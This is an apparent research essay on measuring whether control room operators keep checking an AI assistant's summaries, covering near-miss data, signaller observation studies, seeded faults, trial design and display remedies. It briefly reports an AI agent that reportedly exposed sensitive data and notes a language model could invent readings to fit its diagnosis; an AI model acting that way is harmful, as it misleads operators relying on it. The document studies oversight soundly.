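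In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) argued that neither the ratio nor the conclusion has a sound basis. Nobody has been able to find Heinrich's original data. Heinrich wrote in his first edition that all 330 accidents had the same cause, called them "similar" in the second, and added in the third that they involved the same person, without explaining any of these changes. He counted any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation authority as a "major injury", so the ratio never described deaths or disasters. Manuele pointed out that, under the ratio, a construction worker who falls from the tenth floor would have a ten in eleven chance of escaping unhurt.

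Manuele's evidence that serious injuries don't fall in proportion to minor ones comes from US workers' compensation claims between 1999 and 2003. Claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell by about a third as much as those worth less than $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell by about a fifth as much. Since the larger claims also fell, minor and serious injuries may still be connected to some degree.

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) compared the incidents at each of 27,446 US mines in one year with whether anyone died there the next. Each additional reportable event without an injury was associated with 8 percent higher odds of a death, or 2 percent after adjusting for hours worked and other kinds of incident. After the same adjustment, each permanently disabling injury was associated with 37 percent higher odds, while less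 severe injuries had no significant link.

These results support a weak version of Heinrich's idea. Near misses helped somewhat to predict future deaths, but most of the simple link between the two reflected other differences between mines, such as their size. If the 2 percent figure applied to a control room, a rise from four to six near misses would mean only 4 percent higher odds of a death. The comparison is loose because the law requires mines to report specific physical events, such as roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, while deciding what counts as a near miss in a control room depends much more on someone's judgement.

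The kind of near miss probably matters more than the number. Manuele accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a high-energy source. Air nearly entering a tank of flammable solvent is a warning about explosions, but a stumble on the control room stairs is not. If a plant counts both in one total, fixing the stairs can lower that total without reducing the risk of an explosion.

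*Recommended Practice 754*, the American Petroleum Institute's standard for refineries and petrochemical plants, separates different kinds of event by sorting measures of process safety into four tiers. Its third edition was published in 2021. The institute developed the standard after a recommendation from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

| Tier | What it covers | Possible example from the solvent tank |
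|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of greater consequence | A large solvent spill that causes a fire |
| 2 | Releases of lesser consequence | A smaller solvent spill |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Low pressure triggers an automatic shutdown |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | The vent valve's inspection is overdue |

The near miss with the gauge might not appear in the first three tiers, since no solvent escaped and no automatic shutdown occurred. Companies define their own Tier 4 measures, and API's examples include completing safety training on schedule and holding emergency drills. A company could add the verification rate, so that a decline in checking would be visible before any release occurred. But API intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use, so regulators and other plants might not see the result.

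### What 337 signalling incidents revealed

In its *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020), Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) tried to learn about control room work from many incidents. Investigators collected 298 entries from daily incident logs, 19 rail industry investigation reports and 20 of RAIB's own. They also watched and interviewed signallers at four locations.

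Some of the near misses became known because people outside the signalling centre saw them. In 2014, a signaller confused signal LR224 with LR244 and let five people start work on a line while a train was still approaching. They moved clear two or three seconds before it passed at 102 mph. In another case, a train driver saw a tractor leave a crossing just ahead. If air nearly enters a tank at four in the morning, there may be nobody outside the control room to see it.

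Errors in closing a line to protect track workers made up 174 of the 298 log entries but a much smaller share of the investigation reports. Many of these errors had not put a train near any workers. A researcher who read only the investigations would have underestimated how often this protection failed.

RAIB also had trouble finding a fair denominator. Signal boxes with mechanical levers were about 60 percent of signalling locations but had only 19.5 percent of the incidents. RAIB urged caution about this comparison because a modern centre has about five workstations on average, each controlling a much larger area than a lever box, and it lacked accurate figures for such differences.

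The same difficulty affects the investigation's evidence on automation. Locations with computer workstations accounted for a smaller share of incidents involving train movements than of all incidents. RAIB thought automatic route setting, which sets trains' routes from the timetable, might be the reason. This is plausible, but the counts can't separate its effect from other differences between locations. The study of signallers' work, rather than the counts, revealed the drawbacks. Signallers could feel detached from the task, got little feedback on the software's decisions, and had extra work when they needed to override it.

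The investigations often went no further than the individual signaller. Fifteen of the 19 industry reports classified the signaller's behaviour as a "slip/lapse", and all 19 led to retraining, monitoring or development for the signaller. Some local managers who carried out investigations felt that the official flowchart forced them to name an individual cause when the evidence pointed elsewhere. If an AI assistant had misled the signaller, an investigation like this might well record a lapse of attention and recommend more training.

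The rail industry's standard list of ten factors had none specifically for the informal knowledge that signallers build up through experience. When RAIB added one and reread the 39 investigation reports, the new factor was the most frequent. Incident databases could add a field for an assistant's advice in the same way. Much of the useful detail in the rail industry's database was in free text, which was hard to search.

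### Incident records since 2025

No public incident report from 2025 or 2026 appears to name an AI assistant as a factor in an industrial control room event. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, added 148 entries between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them into ten groups, none of them for control rooms. The group for physical systems covers robotaxis, delivery robots, autonomous vessels and similar machines. In the closest case, which happened in an office, an AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees.

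Someone searching quickly can mistake entries about power grids for relevant cases. OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes damage to batteries, generators and cooling units from the uneven electricity demand of AI computing. It does not involve an operator who trusted a wrong summary.

The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, partly because the rules don't require people to report the relevant events. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened, which leaves out near misses. They also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses involving AI, although mature high-risk industries have such systems for other hazards. Atherton warns that clusters in the database partly reflect what its editors chose to research, so a category may be empty only because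 nobody has looked for incidents of that kind.

Workers may see more AI errors than the databases contain. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reported in October on a survey in which 20 percent of workers had witnessed an adverse outcome associated with an AI error in a safety document. Several of them may have seen the same event, and the survey was not about control rooms. Still, a figure that high suggests that AI errors at work are more common than public reports of them.

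There has also been little time for incidents to occur in control rooms that use AI assistants. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) described a pilot in July 2025 as the first use of AI of this kind by a US grid operator, starting with managing outages. If twenty control rooms had each used an assistant for a year without a reported incident, the yearly chance of an incident in each room could still be as high as 14 percent, or 56 percent if only one incident in four became public.

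## Why measure on the control room floor, and how?

No published study appears to have followed control room operators from before an AI assistant arrived until a year or more afterwards. Experiments on checking lasted hours or days, and alarm logs and near-miss reports leave out most of the checks operators make or skip. A plant that wants to know whether its operators still check has to measure them at work.

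### What a short experiment leaves out

The aid in Skitka's simulated flights failed on 12 of 100 events in a little over an hour. Critical events can be much rarer in a control room. Craig estimated in 1984 that in some industrial monitoring jobs a critical signal appears about once every two weeks. At that rate, 100 signals would take almost four years. An assistant that failed on 12 percent of them would fail about three times a year. One that failed on 1 percent would fail about once in four years, so some operators would change jobs before they saw a failure.

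*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how well radiologists detect cancer in their normal work, where it is rare, and in a laboratory. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 percent to 1 percent, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12 percent of the cancers.

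The two settings differed in rarity, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory cases were a test and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them try harder in the clinic, so rarity is the likelier cause of the extra misses there. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected fewer than half the misses it had.

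Habits also change over weeks. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes a month-long trial by a US road safety institute. At first, volunteers were about as attentive with the automation on as when driving manually. After a month, the ten who used software that steers and controls speed were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, repeated the analysis with 29 more drivers in three groups. Distraction rose between the first and second fortnight in two groups, but in the third it was high from the start. Comparing early with late use would have shown no change in the third group, so researchers also need to measure people working without the automation.

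Most laboratory participants work alone, whereas operators have colleagues who might catch their mistakes. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) examined how well airline crews do this. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 normal flights and noted every departure from procedure, however small. He recorded 899, and the crews caught or discussed only 18 percent of them. Pilots left out a required verification 113 times, and the crew caught the omission once.

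Dismukes and Berman compare their 18 percent with 63 percent in a flight simulator study. Some of the gap arises because Berman recorded trivial deviations that other researchers would have ignored, but Dismukes and Berman also think simulators don't fully capture the pressures of real flights. Rank also mattered, with captains catching 27.9 percent of the other pilot's deviations when monitoring and first officers 12.1 percent. A junior operator who notices that the nitrogen reading contradicts the assistant's summary may likewise hesitate to tell a senior colleague who has already accepted it.

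Experienced workers also develop shortcuts. According to guidance from the US aviation regulator, *Line Operations Safety Audits* (FAA, 2006), pilots rarely show them during a formal check, when they usually fly "by the book". A control room crew might start pasting the assistant's summary into the handover log, which would pass any error to the next crew as if a person had confirmed it. A laboratory experiment would include that habit only if somebody had already seen it in a control room.

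Real work may also make people more careful. An operator whose colleagues walk past the solvent tank every day has more reason to check it than a student has to check a simulated one. Laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate complacency at a particular plant.

### What simulators do better

In a simulator, trainers can test whether a crew notices a solvent leak without causing a real one. They can give every crew the same severe fault, know exactly what is wrong, let the full consequences of a bad decision unfold, and pause to ask what the operators know. During a year of observation in a working control room, a severe fault may never occur, and if one does, only one crew will face it.

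A plant can therefore use the simulator to test crews on severe faults and on diagnosis with the assistant switched off, and use the control room to measure everyday checking. It can also present the same mild discrepancies in both places, following the radiologists' design. If crews catch 90 percent of them in the simulator and 60 percent at work, managers have reason to doubt the simulator's percentages for severe faults as well. The gap may differ for severe faults, since operators pay more attention to a serious upset than to a mild discrepancy.

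### Watching signallers at work

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, took their measurements in working control rooms, where they watched railway signallers at four UK signalling centres supervise Automatic Route Setting. This software sets routes from the timetable and decides which late train goes first, but it doesn't show which route it will set next. A signaller who disagrees with it, or expects to, can set a route before it does or block it on one stretch of track.

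A researcher observed 21 signallers on eight workstations in 24 sessions, each from 4:30 to 6:00 in the afternoon. Every five seconds she recorded what the signaller was doing, making 1,080 entries per session. She observed each workstation three times, always during the same hours, so its traffic should have been almost identical in each session.

| Activity | What counted | Average share of time | Range |
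|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching the screens and doing nothing else | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time | Anything unrelated to current signalling, including breaks | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | Looking up timetables and delays | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | Setting routes or using the software's keyboard | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | Calls and talk about current traffic | 8% | 0.4–21% |

One centre also had cameras at level crossings, which took up most of the remaining time there.

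The researchers used posture as a sign of how closely signallers were monitoring. In a pilot study they had noticed five postures, from sitting up with a hand on the trackball to leaning back with both hands behind the head. Five were too many to code reliably every few seconds, so they kept two, sitting up for active monitoring and sitting back for passive monitoring. Signallers spent 21 percent of their time in active monitoring, in spells averaging 13 seconds, and 27 percent in passive monitoring, in spells averaging 27 seconds.

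Signallers often intervened right after a passive spell, so they were still taking in information while they sat back. Balfe and colleagues suggest that relaxing between decisions may be an effective way to manage workload. But posture is an indirect measure, and a signaller who faces the screen may be thinking about something else. A second observer who coded the same activity agreed with the first 80 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

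Signallers differed widely even on the same workstation. Balfe and colleagues concluded that how much a signaller monitors depends more on the individual than on the traffic. However, they observed three signallers twice, and those repeat sessions make the conclusion less certain. One signaller behaved almost identically both times. Another's sessions differed, partly because one was disrupted. The third intervened far more in one session than in the other, although the workstation was the same and trains ran smoothly on both days. Some of the apparent difference between people may therefore be a difference between days, so a study of an AI assistant would need several sessions with each operator.

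The signallers also rated 19 statements about the software. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, and that they trusted it. Low and high interveners differed more clearly in their ratings of understanding than in any other aspect of trust, but did not differ in their ratings of the software's competence. In laboratory studies, by contrast, reliability and competence usually matter most. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding makes more of a difference in a safety-critical system, where the equipment is always fairly reliable and the operators are well trained.

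This result comes from only 19 signallers. The study tested 19 statements against three activities, which makes 57 comparisons. About three would reach significance by chance, and nine did. The overall pattern is probably real, but any single link could be a coincidence. The questionnaire also recorded whether signallers felt they understood the software, but did not test whether they did.

Signallers with the most quiet time were more likely to find the software easy to understand, and to believe it was right when they were unsure. They may have known when they could safely relax, or they may have been complacent. The researchers can't tell which, because they did not record how often signallers missed the software's mistakes. The researchers also found no link between trust and time spent monitoring, so a manager could not have used a trust survey to find out who was watching the screens.

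Automatic Route Setting had been in use since the late 1980s, and every participant had at least five years' experience with it. Balfe and colleagues watched most of them only once, so the study cannot show whether signallers had monitored more when the software was new. The software also follows programmed rules, which a signaller can learn over time. An assistant built on a language model may describe the same fault differently from one night to the next and may change with each update, so operators may never understand it as thoroughly.

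### What each method shows

Posture alone could not settle whether the quiet signallers were complacent, and other methods have gaps of their own.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Observer in the room | Conversations, calls, posture and workarounds | What people are thinking, and what they do when nobody is watching |
| Display log | Which readings operators opened on every shift, and when | Calls, displays that were already open, and whether anyone took the reading in |
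| Eye tracking | Where operators looked, including at displays already open | Whether they understood what they saw |
| Awareness questions | What operators know about the plant at that moment | Knowledge nobody asks about |
| Seeded faults | Whether operators catch a known discrepancy | Severe faults, which nobody can safely plant |
| Periods without the assistant | Whether operators can still work unaided | How they behave when they expect help |

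*Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010), the thesis that contains the signaller observations, shows the value of combining methods. Interviews explained what the observer could only count. Signallers said, for example, that poor planning data and the software's weakness during disruption caused problems. A simulator experiment then added eye-tracking data and a comparison between levels of automation.

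Awareness questions are harder to use in a working control room than in a simulator, because nobody can pause the plant to ask them. During a quiet period, an observer can ask one short question, such as "What is the nitrogen flow on the solvent tank?", and note whether the operator answers from memory or looks it up. The question draws the operator's attention to the tank, so the observer should not ask about anything involved in a seeded fault.

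Periods without the assistant can happen by accident. *Generative AI at Work* (2023) studied customer support staff who received suggested replies from an AI assistant. The software sometimes failed, leaving staff to answer customers alone. According to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, they still outperformed staff who had never used it. The benefit was greater for people who had used the assistant longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

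This is good evidence from real work that AI assistance doesn't always cause deskilling. But a support agent can remember a good answer and use it again, while an operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to work out a new one. The most skilled agents gained no speed from the assistant, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly while they had it. A plant should therefore report its veterans' results separately, because gains among newcomers could hide a loss.

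### Measuring the verification rate

To calculate the verification rate, someone first splits each summary into separate statements, such as that the pressure is falling and that the vent is leaking in the tank example. An engineer who hasn't seen what the operator did then lists the readings that would test each statement, such as the nitrogen flow for the vent.

The display log shows whether the operator opened those readings after the summary appeared and before taking the first action. Many statements lead to no action, especially reassuring ones such as "No change on the solvent tank", so these need a time limit instead, perhaps 15 minutes. Soon after the shift, someone should ask the operator about a sample of statements to find checks that the log missed.

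A plant can check a random sample of statements instead of every one. A sample of 200 a month would estimate a rate of 50 percent to within about 7 percentage points. Two people should classify part of the sample independently, because such judgements are easy to get wrong. After IIHS published its driving results, it found errors in how its researchers had coded the video and had to recalculate the results.

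The average checking rate can also hide which statements operators check. An operator who checks nine trivial statements and skips the one about a flammable solvent still checks 90 percent of the statements. Before anyone sees the results, engineers should grade each statement by the harm an error in it could do, and they should report the serious ones separately. The plant should also record what share of the necessary readings the operator opened, as the AutoCAMS researchers did.

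Software suppliers may instead offer the share of suggestions that people accept, because it is easy to log. In *Generative AI at Work*, staff followed 38 percent of suggestions on average, and those who had followed few at first followed more over the next months. They may have come to trust the software more, or found by checking that its suggestions were good. Staff could have a high acceptance rate whether they checked every suggestion or none.

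The verification rate also has no baseline, because operators have no statements to check before they start using the assistant. Researchers can create one by running the assistant for some months before installation with its output hidden from operators, and counting how often operators open the relevant readings anyway. If operators looked at the evidence for 70 percent of the hidden statements and later check only 30 percent of the visible ones, the assistant has probably replaced some of their own search. If the hidden output reports something dangerous that the crew seems to have missed, an engineer must tell the crew at once, even though the study loses that data point.

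Even when the rate is high, operators may not take in what they open, as the AutoCAMS experiments showed. A study therefore needs a second main outcome, the share of known discrepancies that operators catch.

### Planting faults safely

Airports have long tested security officers with threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these events, from 728 officers at one European airport over four years, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The system's target was to add a threat to 2.9 percent of bags, and officers learned immediately whether an item they suspected was a projection.

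To check whether the projection scores predicted how well officers caught real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle actual prohibited items through security. Officers caught 79 percent of these items. An officer whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50 percent better odds of catching the real item. Planted faults can therefore measure something useful, although officers caught more of the projected threats than the real ones. In an earlier study at another airport, officers considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic.

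Scores also became less informative over the years, because they differed less between officers as the average climbed above 90 percent. Officers had either improved or come to recognise the pictures. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of representative items and combining data over many events before judging anyone.

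A control room can't plant nearly as many faults. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 events per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. They confirmed that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, describes how reliability changes with the number of events:

*r*₂ = *k* × *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁)

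Here *r*₁ is the known reliability, *r*₂ is the reliability with a different number of events, and *k* is the new number divided by the old. With 12 seeded faults a year, *k* is 0.12 and the reliability falls to about 0.22. If operators vary about as much as security officers do, nearly four-fifths of the variation in their yearly scores would be due to chance. Seeded faults can measure a group of crews, but rankings of individual operators would mostly reflect chance.

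The plant should place seeded faults only on equipment that can't hurt anyone. Suppose a second solvent tank is empty, isolated and open for inspection. To test whether operators catch a wrong statement, the assistant's summary could describe the tank's pressure as a steady 20 millibars when the gauge shows zero. To test for omission errors, an engineer could feed the same gauge a slowly drifting test signal that the assistant doesn't mention. The engineer can also run the drifting signal before the assistant is installed, to provide a baseline.

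Nobody should ever alter a safety alarm, a reading from equipment in service, or any signal that an automatic protection system uses. Faults should never be seeded during start-ups, shutdowns, alarm floods or short-staffed shifts. A supervisor outside the crew should know about each seeded fault, watch for its effects and cancel it before anyone changes the plant or sends a field operator to investigate. Afterwards, the supervisor should tell the crew and correct the shift log, so that the false reading doesn't pass to the next shift. Evans and colleagues took similar care with their mammograms by using fictitious patient details and blocking the cases from any official diagnosis.

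Planting faults is risky because an operator who notices a real contradiction may assume that it's another test. Buser and colleagues warn of a similar risk at airports, where an officer who hears that a suspicious image was not a projected test image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Operators need a rule to treat every discrepancy as real until the supervisor confirms that it was planted.

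Seeding faults also changes the behaviour being measured. As in AutoCAMS, crews who regularly find errors will probably check more than crews elsewhere. Comparisons between groups remain fair if every group gets the same number of seeded faults, but the detection rates may be higher than they would be in a plant without them.

### A study that a company could run

Suppose a company has six similar control rooms with five crews each. It draws lots to divide the rooms into three pairs and introduces the assistant to one pair at a time.

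| Months | First pair of rooms | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| 7–12 | Assistant | No assistant | No assistant |
| 13–18 | Assistant | Assistant | No assistant |
| 19–30 | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |

Every room eventually gets the assistant, which makes the plan easier to accept than one that leaves some rooms out. At the end of month 18, the first pair has used it for a year and the third pair not at all, so the company can compare them over the same season and under the same management. If the third pair had to wait only three months, the company would have no rooms that had gone the year without the assistant for comparison. The last 12 months give every room at least a year of follow-up.

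Drawing lots prevents a problem that arose in *Generative AI at Work*. Managers there chose which staff got the assistant first, and they might have favoured weak or strong performers. The researchers partly corrected for this by using the date when each person's team started with the assistant. The company should also assign whole rooms, not separate crews. If one crew in a room used the assistant and the next didn't, the assistant's conclusions would reach the second crew at handover.

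The main outcomes would be the verification rate and the share of seeded faults that crews catch. With one seeded fault per crew per month, each pair of rooms would produce 60 results between months 13 and 18. If crews without the assistant catch 80 percent of seeded faults, the company's chance of detecting a decline depends on how large the decline is.

| Share caught with the assistant | Chance of detecting the decline, one fault per crew per month | Chance with two per month |
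|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 44% |
| 60% | 69% | 93% |
| 50% | 95% | More than 99% |

These figures assume a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and treat every result as independent. Crews in the same room share habits and supervisors, so the true chances of detecting a real difference between the groups are lower, and with only two rooms in each group they could be much lower. Planting more faults would help, but it would make them less like the rare failures the study is about. Several companies could instead run the same plan and combine their results.

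Small before-and-after comparisons are easy to overinterpret. In an FAA example, the share of flights with an unstable landing approach falls from 16 to 12 percent between two audits, and the airline concludes that its changes worked. If each audit had covered 150 flights, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three.

To measure deskilling, trainers would turn the assistant off and test crews in the simulator during the baseline, at month 18 and at month 30. Each test would use different faults of similar difficulty. Results for operators who joined after the assistant was introduced should be kept separate. The company should also log unplanned outages and every software update.

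Before the study starts, the company should decide what decline would make it change or withdraw the assistant. If the first rooms are missing most seeded faults by month 10, it would be wrong to carry on just to complete the data. The company should also set a standard for success, such as faster fault-finding with no loss of detection, so that it doesn't judge the assistant only by its harms.

### Consent, privacy and discipline

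People behave differently when they know someone is watching. In one hospital, staff used hand sanitiser in the hallways about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) compared human auditors with electronic monitoring and found that the effect of being observed was limited in duration. A plant can check for this effect by comparing how many displays operators open on observed and unobserved shifts. Observers can also change the results by talking with the people they observe. In the signaller study, conversations with the researcher counted as quiet time.

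Airlines have ways to reduce this problem. In a line operations safety audit, trained observers, most of them pilots from the same airline, ride in the cockpit on regular flights. The FAA warns that pilots who think management is spying on them will give an "angel" performance, so its guidance calls for management and the pilots' association to sponsor the audit jointly, and lets any crew refuse an observer without giving a reason. Observers record no names, dates or flight numbers, and interrupt only if they think the flight is in serious and immediate danger. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)* lists similar principles for aircraft maintenance.

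Anonymity is harder to protect in a control room. A display log needs exact times so researchers can match it to the state of the plant, and anyone with the shift roster can then work out who was on duty. Someone outside the company could store the roster and the logs separately and give managers results only for groups of crews. Eye-tracking recordings and audio need stricter limits because they can capture private conversations and signs of tiredness or illness. Researchers should collect them only in short, agreed sessions and delete them after coding.

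Operators can consent to seeded faults without knowing when they will happen, as the 14 radiologists did in writing before their study. Consent means little if refusing could harm someone's career, so managers shouldn't know who declined. The FAA treats an unusually high number of refusals as a sign of a trust problem at the airline.

The European Union requires extra training for airport security officers whose projection scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for a person. At the airport they studied, reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 to 728 events in half a year, far more than any control room could plant.

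Using the data for discipline would also spoil the measurements. An operator who could lose a bonus over a low verification rate can raise the rate by clicking through displays without reading them. The company should therefore agree in writing with operators and their union that it won't use study data to discipline anyone. It can't promise that a regulator or court will never demand the records after an accident, and it should tell operators so before they agree to take part.

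## What keeps operators checking?

Once a company can measure how often operators check the assistant's output, it can test whether changes to training, procedures, staffing or the assistant's display keep them checking. Every remedy takes time or attention from other work, and some popular ones have failed in experiments.

### Describing the plant or recommending an action

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both lead to a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make things worse. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two displays with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that recommended a response.

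Pilots without an aid stalled in 30 percent of icing encounters. Correct information from an aid cut this by 12 points to 18 percent, but wrong information raised it by 59 points to 89 percent. An aid would therefore cause more stalls than it prevented if it were wrong in more than about 17 percent of encounters, which is close to the one in five estimated for AutoCAMS.

Wrong information did the most harm on the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A status display may therefore be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Sarter and Schroeder give process control as an example of such work.

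For the solvent tank, a status line would be "Pressure falling, nitrogen flow at maximum", and a command would be "Replace the vent valve". An operator given only the status line still has to work out the cause, which takes longer but keeps them practising diagnosis. Leaving out the action but still naming the cause may not help much. It made no clear difference in AutoCAMS, perhaps because the action seems obvious once someone has accepted the diagnosis. For slow faults, the assistant could describe the readings first and give its diagnosis only when the operator asks.

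### A confidence value for each statement

Pilots in the first icing experiment could not tell a good recommendation from a bad one. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 15 instructor pilots continually updated information about the aid's confidence, while another 15 knew only its overall reliability. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Those with updated confidence values had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. An operator needs to do the same if the pressure keeps falling after a repair.

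Language models can sound equally sure of everything they write, so a measure of confidence in their answers may have to come from another source. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, averaged accuracy ratings from three language models and displayed the result as a number and a traffic light. Seventy-two physicians worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which the researchers had altered to include serious errors in three cases. Physicians who saw the ratings and a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in earlier tests scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

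This is encouraging because the ratings referred to particular cases, unlike a general warning. But the trial tested the note and the ratings together, so it didn't measure their separate effects. Half the cases contained an error, a far higher rate than an operator would meet. The three models might also be wrong in the same way, as the Royal Majesty's map and chart were, and a green light on a wrong diagnosis could make an operator less likely to check it.

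Good confidence values would let operators check far fewer statements. In the earlier illustration, ten of 10,000 statements contained an error that mattered. Suppose the assistant marks 500 statements as uncertain, and five of the ten errors are among them. At a minute each, checking only the uncertain statements takes about 8 hours instead of 167. Operators find an error in one of every 100 checks, compared with one in 1,000 if they check everything. The other five errors are in statements with high confidence values, so operators still need to check some of those, starting with the ones where an error could cause a fire.

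### Readings beside the words

Showing the evidence for each statement makes checking easier, but only some kinds of evidence help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a language model. The researchers varied whether its answer was right, and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

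| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Average time when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 minutes |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 minutes |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 minutes |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 minutes |

People agreed with many wrong answers because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong by themselves. Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, while explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. When participants got both, the links lost most of their benefit. Similarly, if a control room assistant writes a persuasive paragraph above a row of readings, the paragraph might undo most of the benefit of showing the readings.

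Participants opened a link only about 28 percent of the time. Links also made them more confident in their final answers, even when the model was wrong, so a source can reassure people who never open it. Showing operators the nitrogen flow directly would probably work better than giving them a button that opens the trend.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and participants did better with those. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures that put the share at about half. Numbers in the text can therefore expose an error if they are real. In a control room, the control system should supply the values directly, because a language model could invent a reading that fits its diagnosis.

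The links added about 11 seconds to each question that the model answered correctly. If a control room assistant made one serious error in 1,000 statements, and operators responded as these participants did, they would spend about 190 extra minutes on those statements and catch 0.1 more errors on average, or about 32 hours for each additional error caught. The comparison is rough, because a gauge on the same screen is quicker to read than a website, and the links also helped people accept correct answers. But it is a good reason to make each check very short.

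*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. If an operator has to open four displays to check a one-line diagnosis, checking may take as much effort as making the diagnosis alone. A designer could put the readings from those displays in one panel, each with its time and its trend over the past few hours. An engineer should choose the readings for each kind of fault, including any that would contradict the diagnosis, such as zero nitrogen flow, because an assistant that selects its own evidence may leave them out.

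The panel also needs to show which readings are missing or out of date. The case for this comes mainly from accidents. If the second pressure gauge has been out of service since Monday, operators could miss a grey symbol in the corner, like the small letters on the Royal Majesty's receiver. It would be safer for the assistant to replace the statement that depends on the gauge with "Second gauge unavailable since Monday". A list of equipment that the assistant did not examine would also help with omission errors, although operators would soon stop reading a long one.

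### Asking for the operator's view first

An operator who has to name a likely cause before seeing the assistant's diagnosis gets some practice at diagnosing and has their own answer to compare with the assistant's. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions. In quick one-off decisions, they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 70 clinicians did better when they saw a customised GPT-4's analysis before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent on written cases, and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be chance. Clinicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored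 significantly higher than those who gave their own first, by 8.9 points.

This result is evidence against asking for the person's view first, at least when the assistant is good. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so clinicians who saw its answer early mostly got good advice. The trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, against which an independent opinion should help most.

Clinicians who went first also spent 57 seconds longer on each case, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers left out six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was significant.

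In the trial, the AI also received the clinician's diagnoses when the clinician went first, and apparently followed them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the clinician went first, but in only 3 percent when the AI did. A plant that asks for the operator's view should record it but withhold it from the assistant until the assistant has produced its own diagnosis.

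Which question people are asked matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Some were asked to identify the plan's assumptions, some to consider what would happen if a step changed, some to do both, and a control group to do neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Adding the question about changing a step seemed to bring no further benefit and may have done harm.

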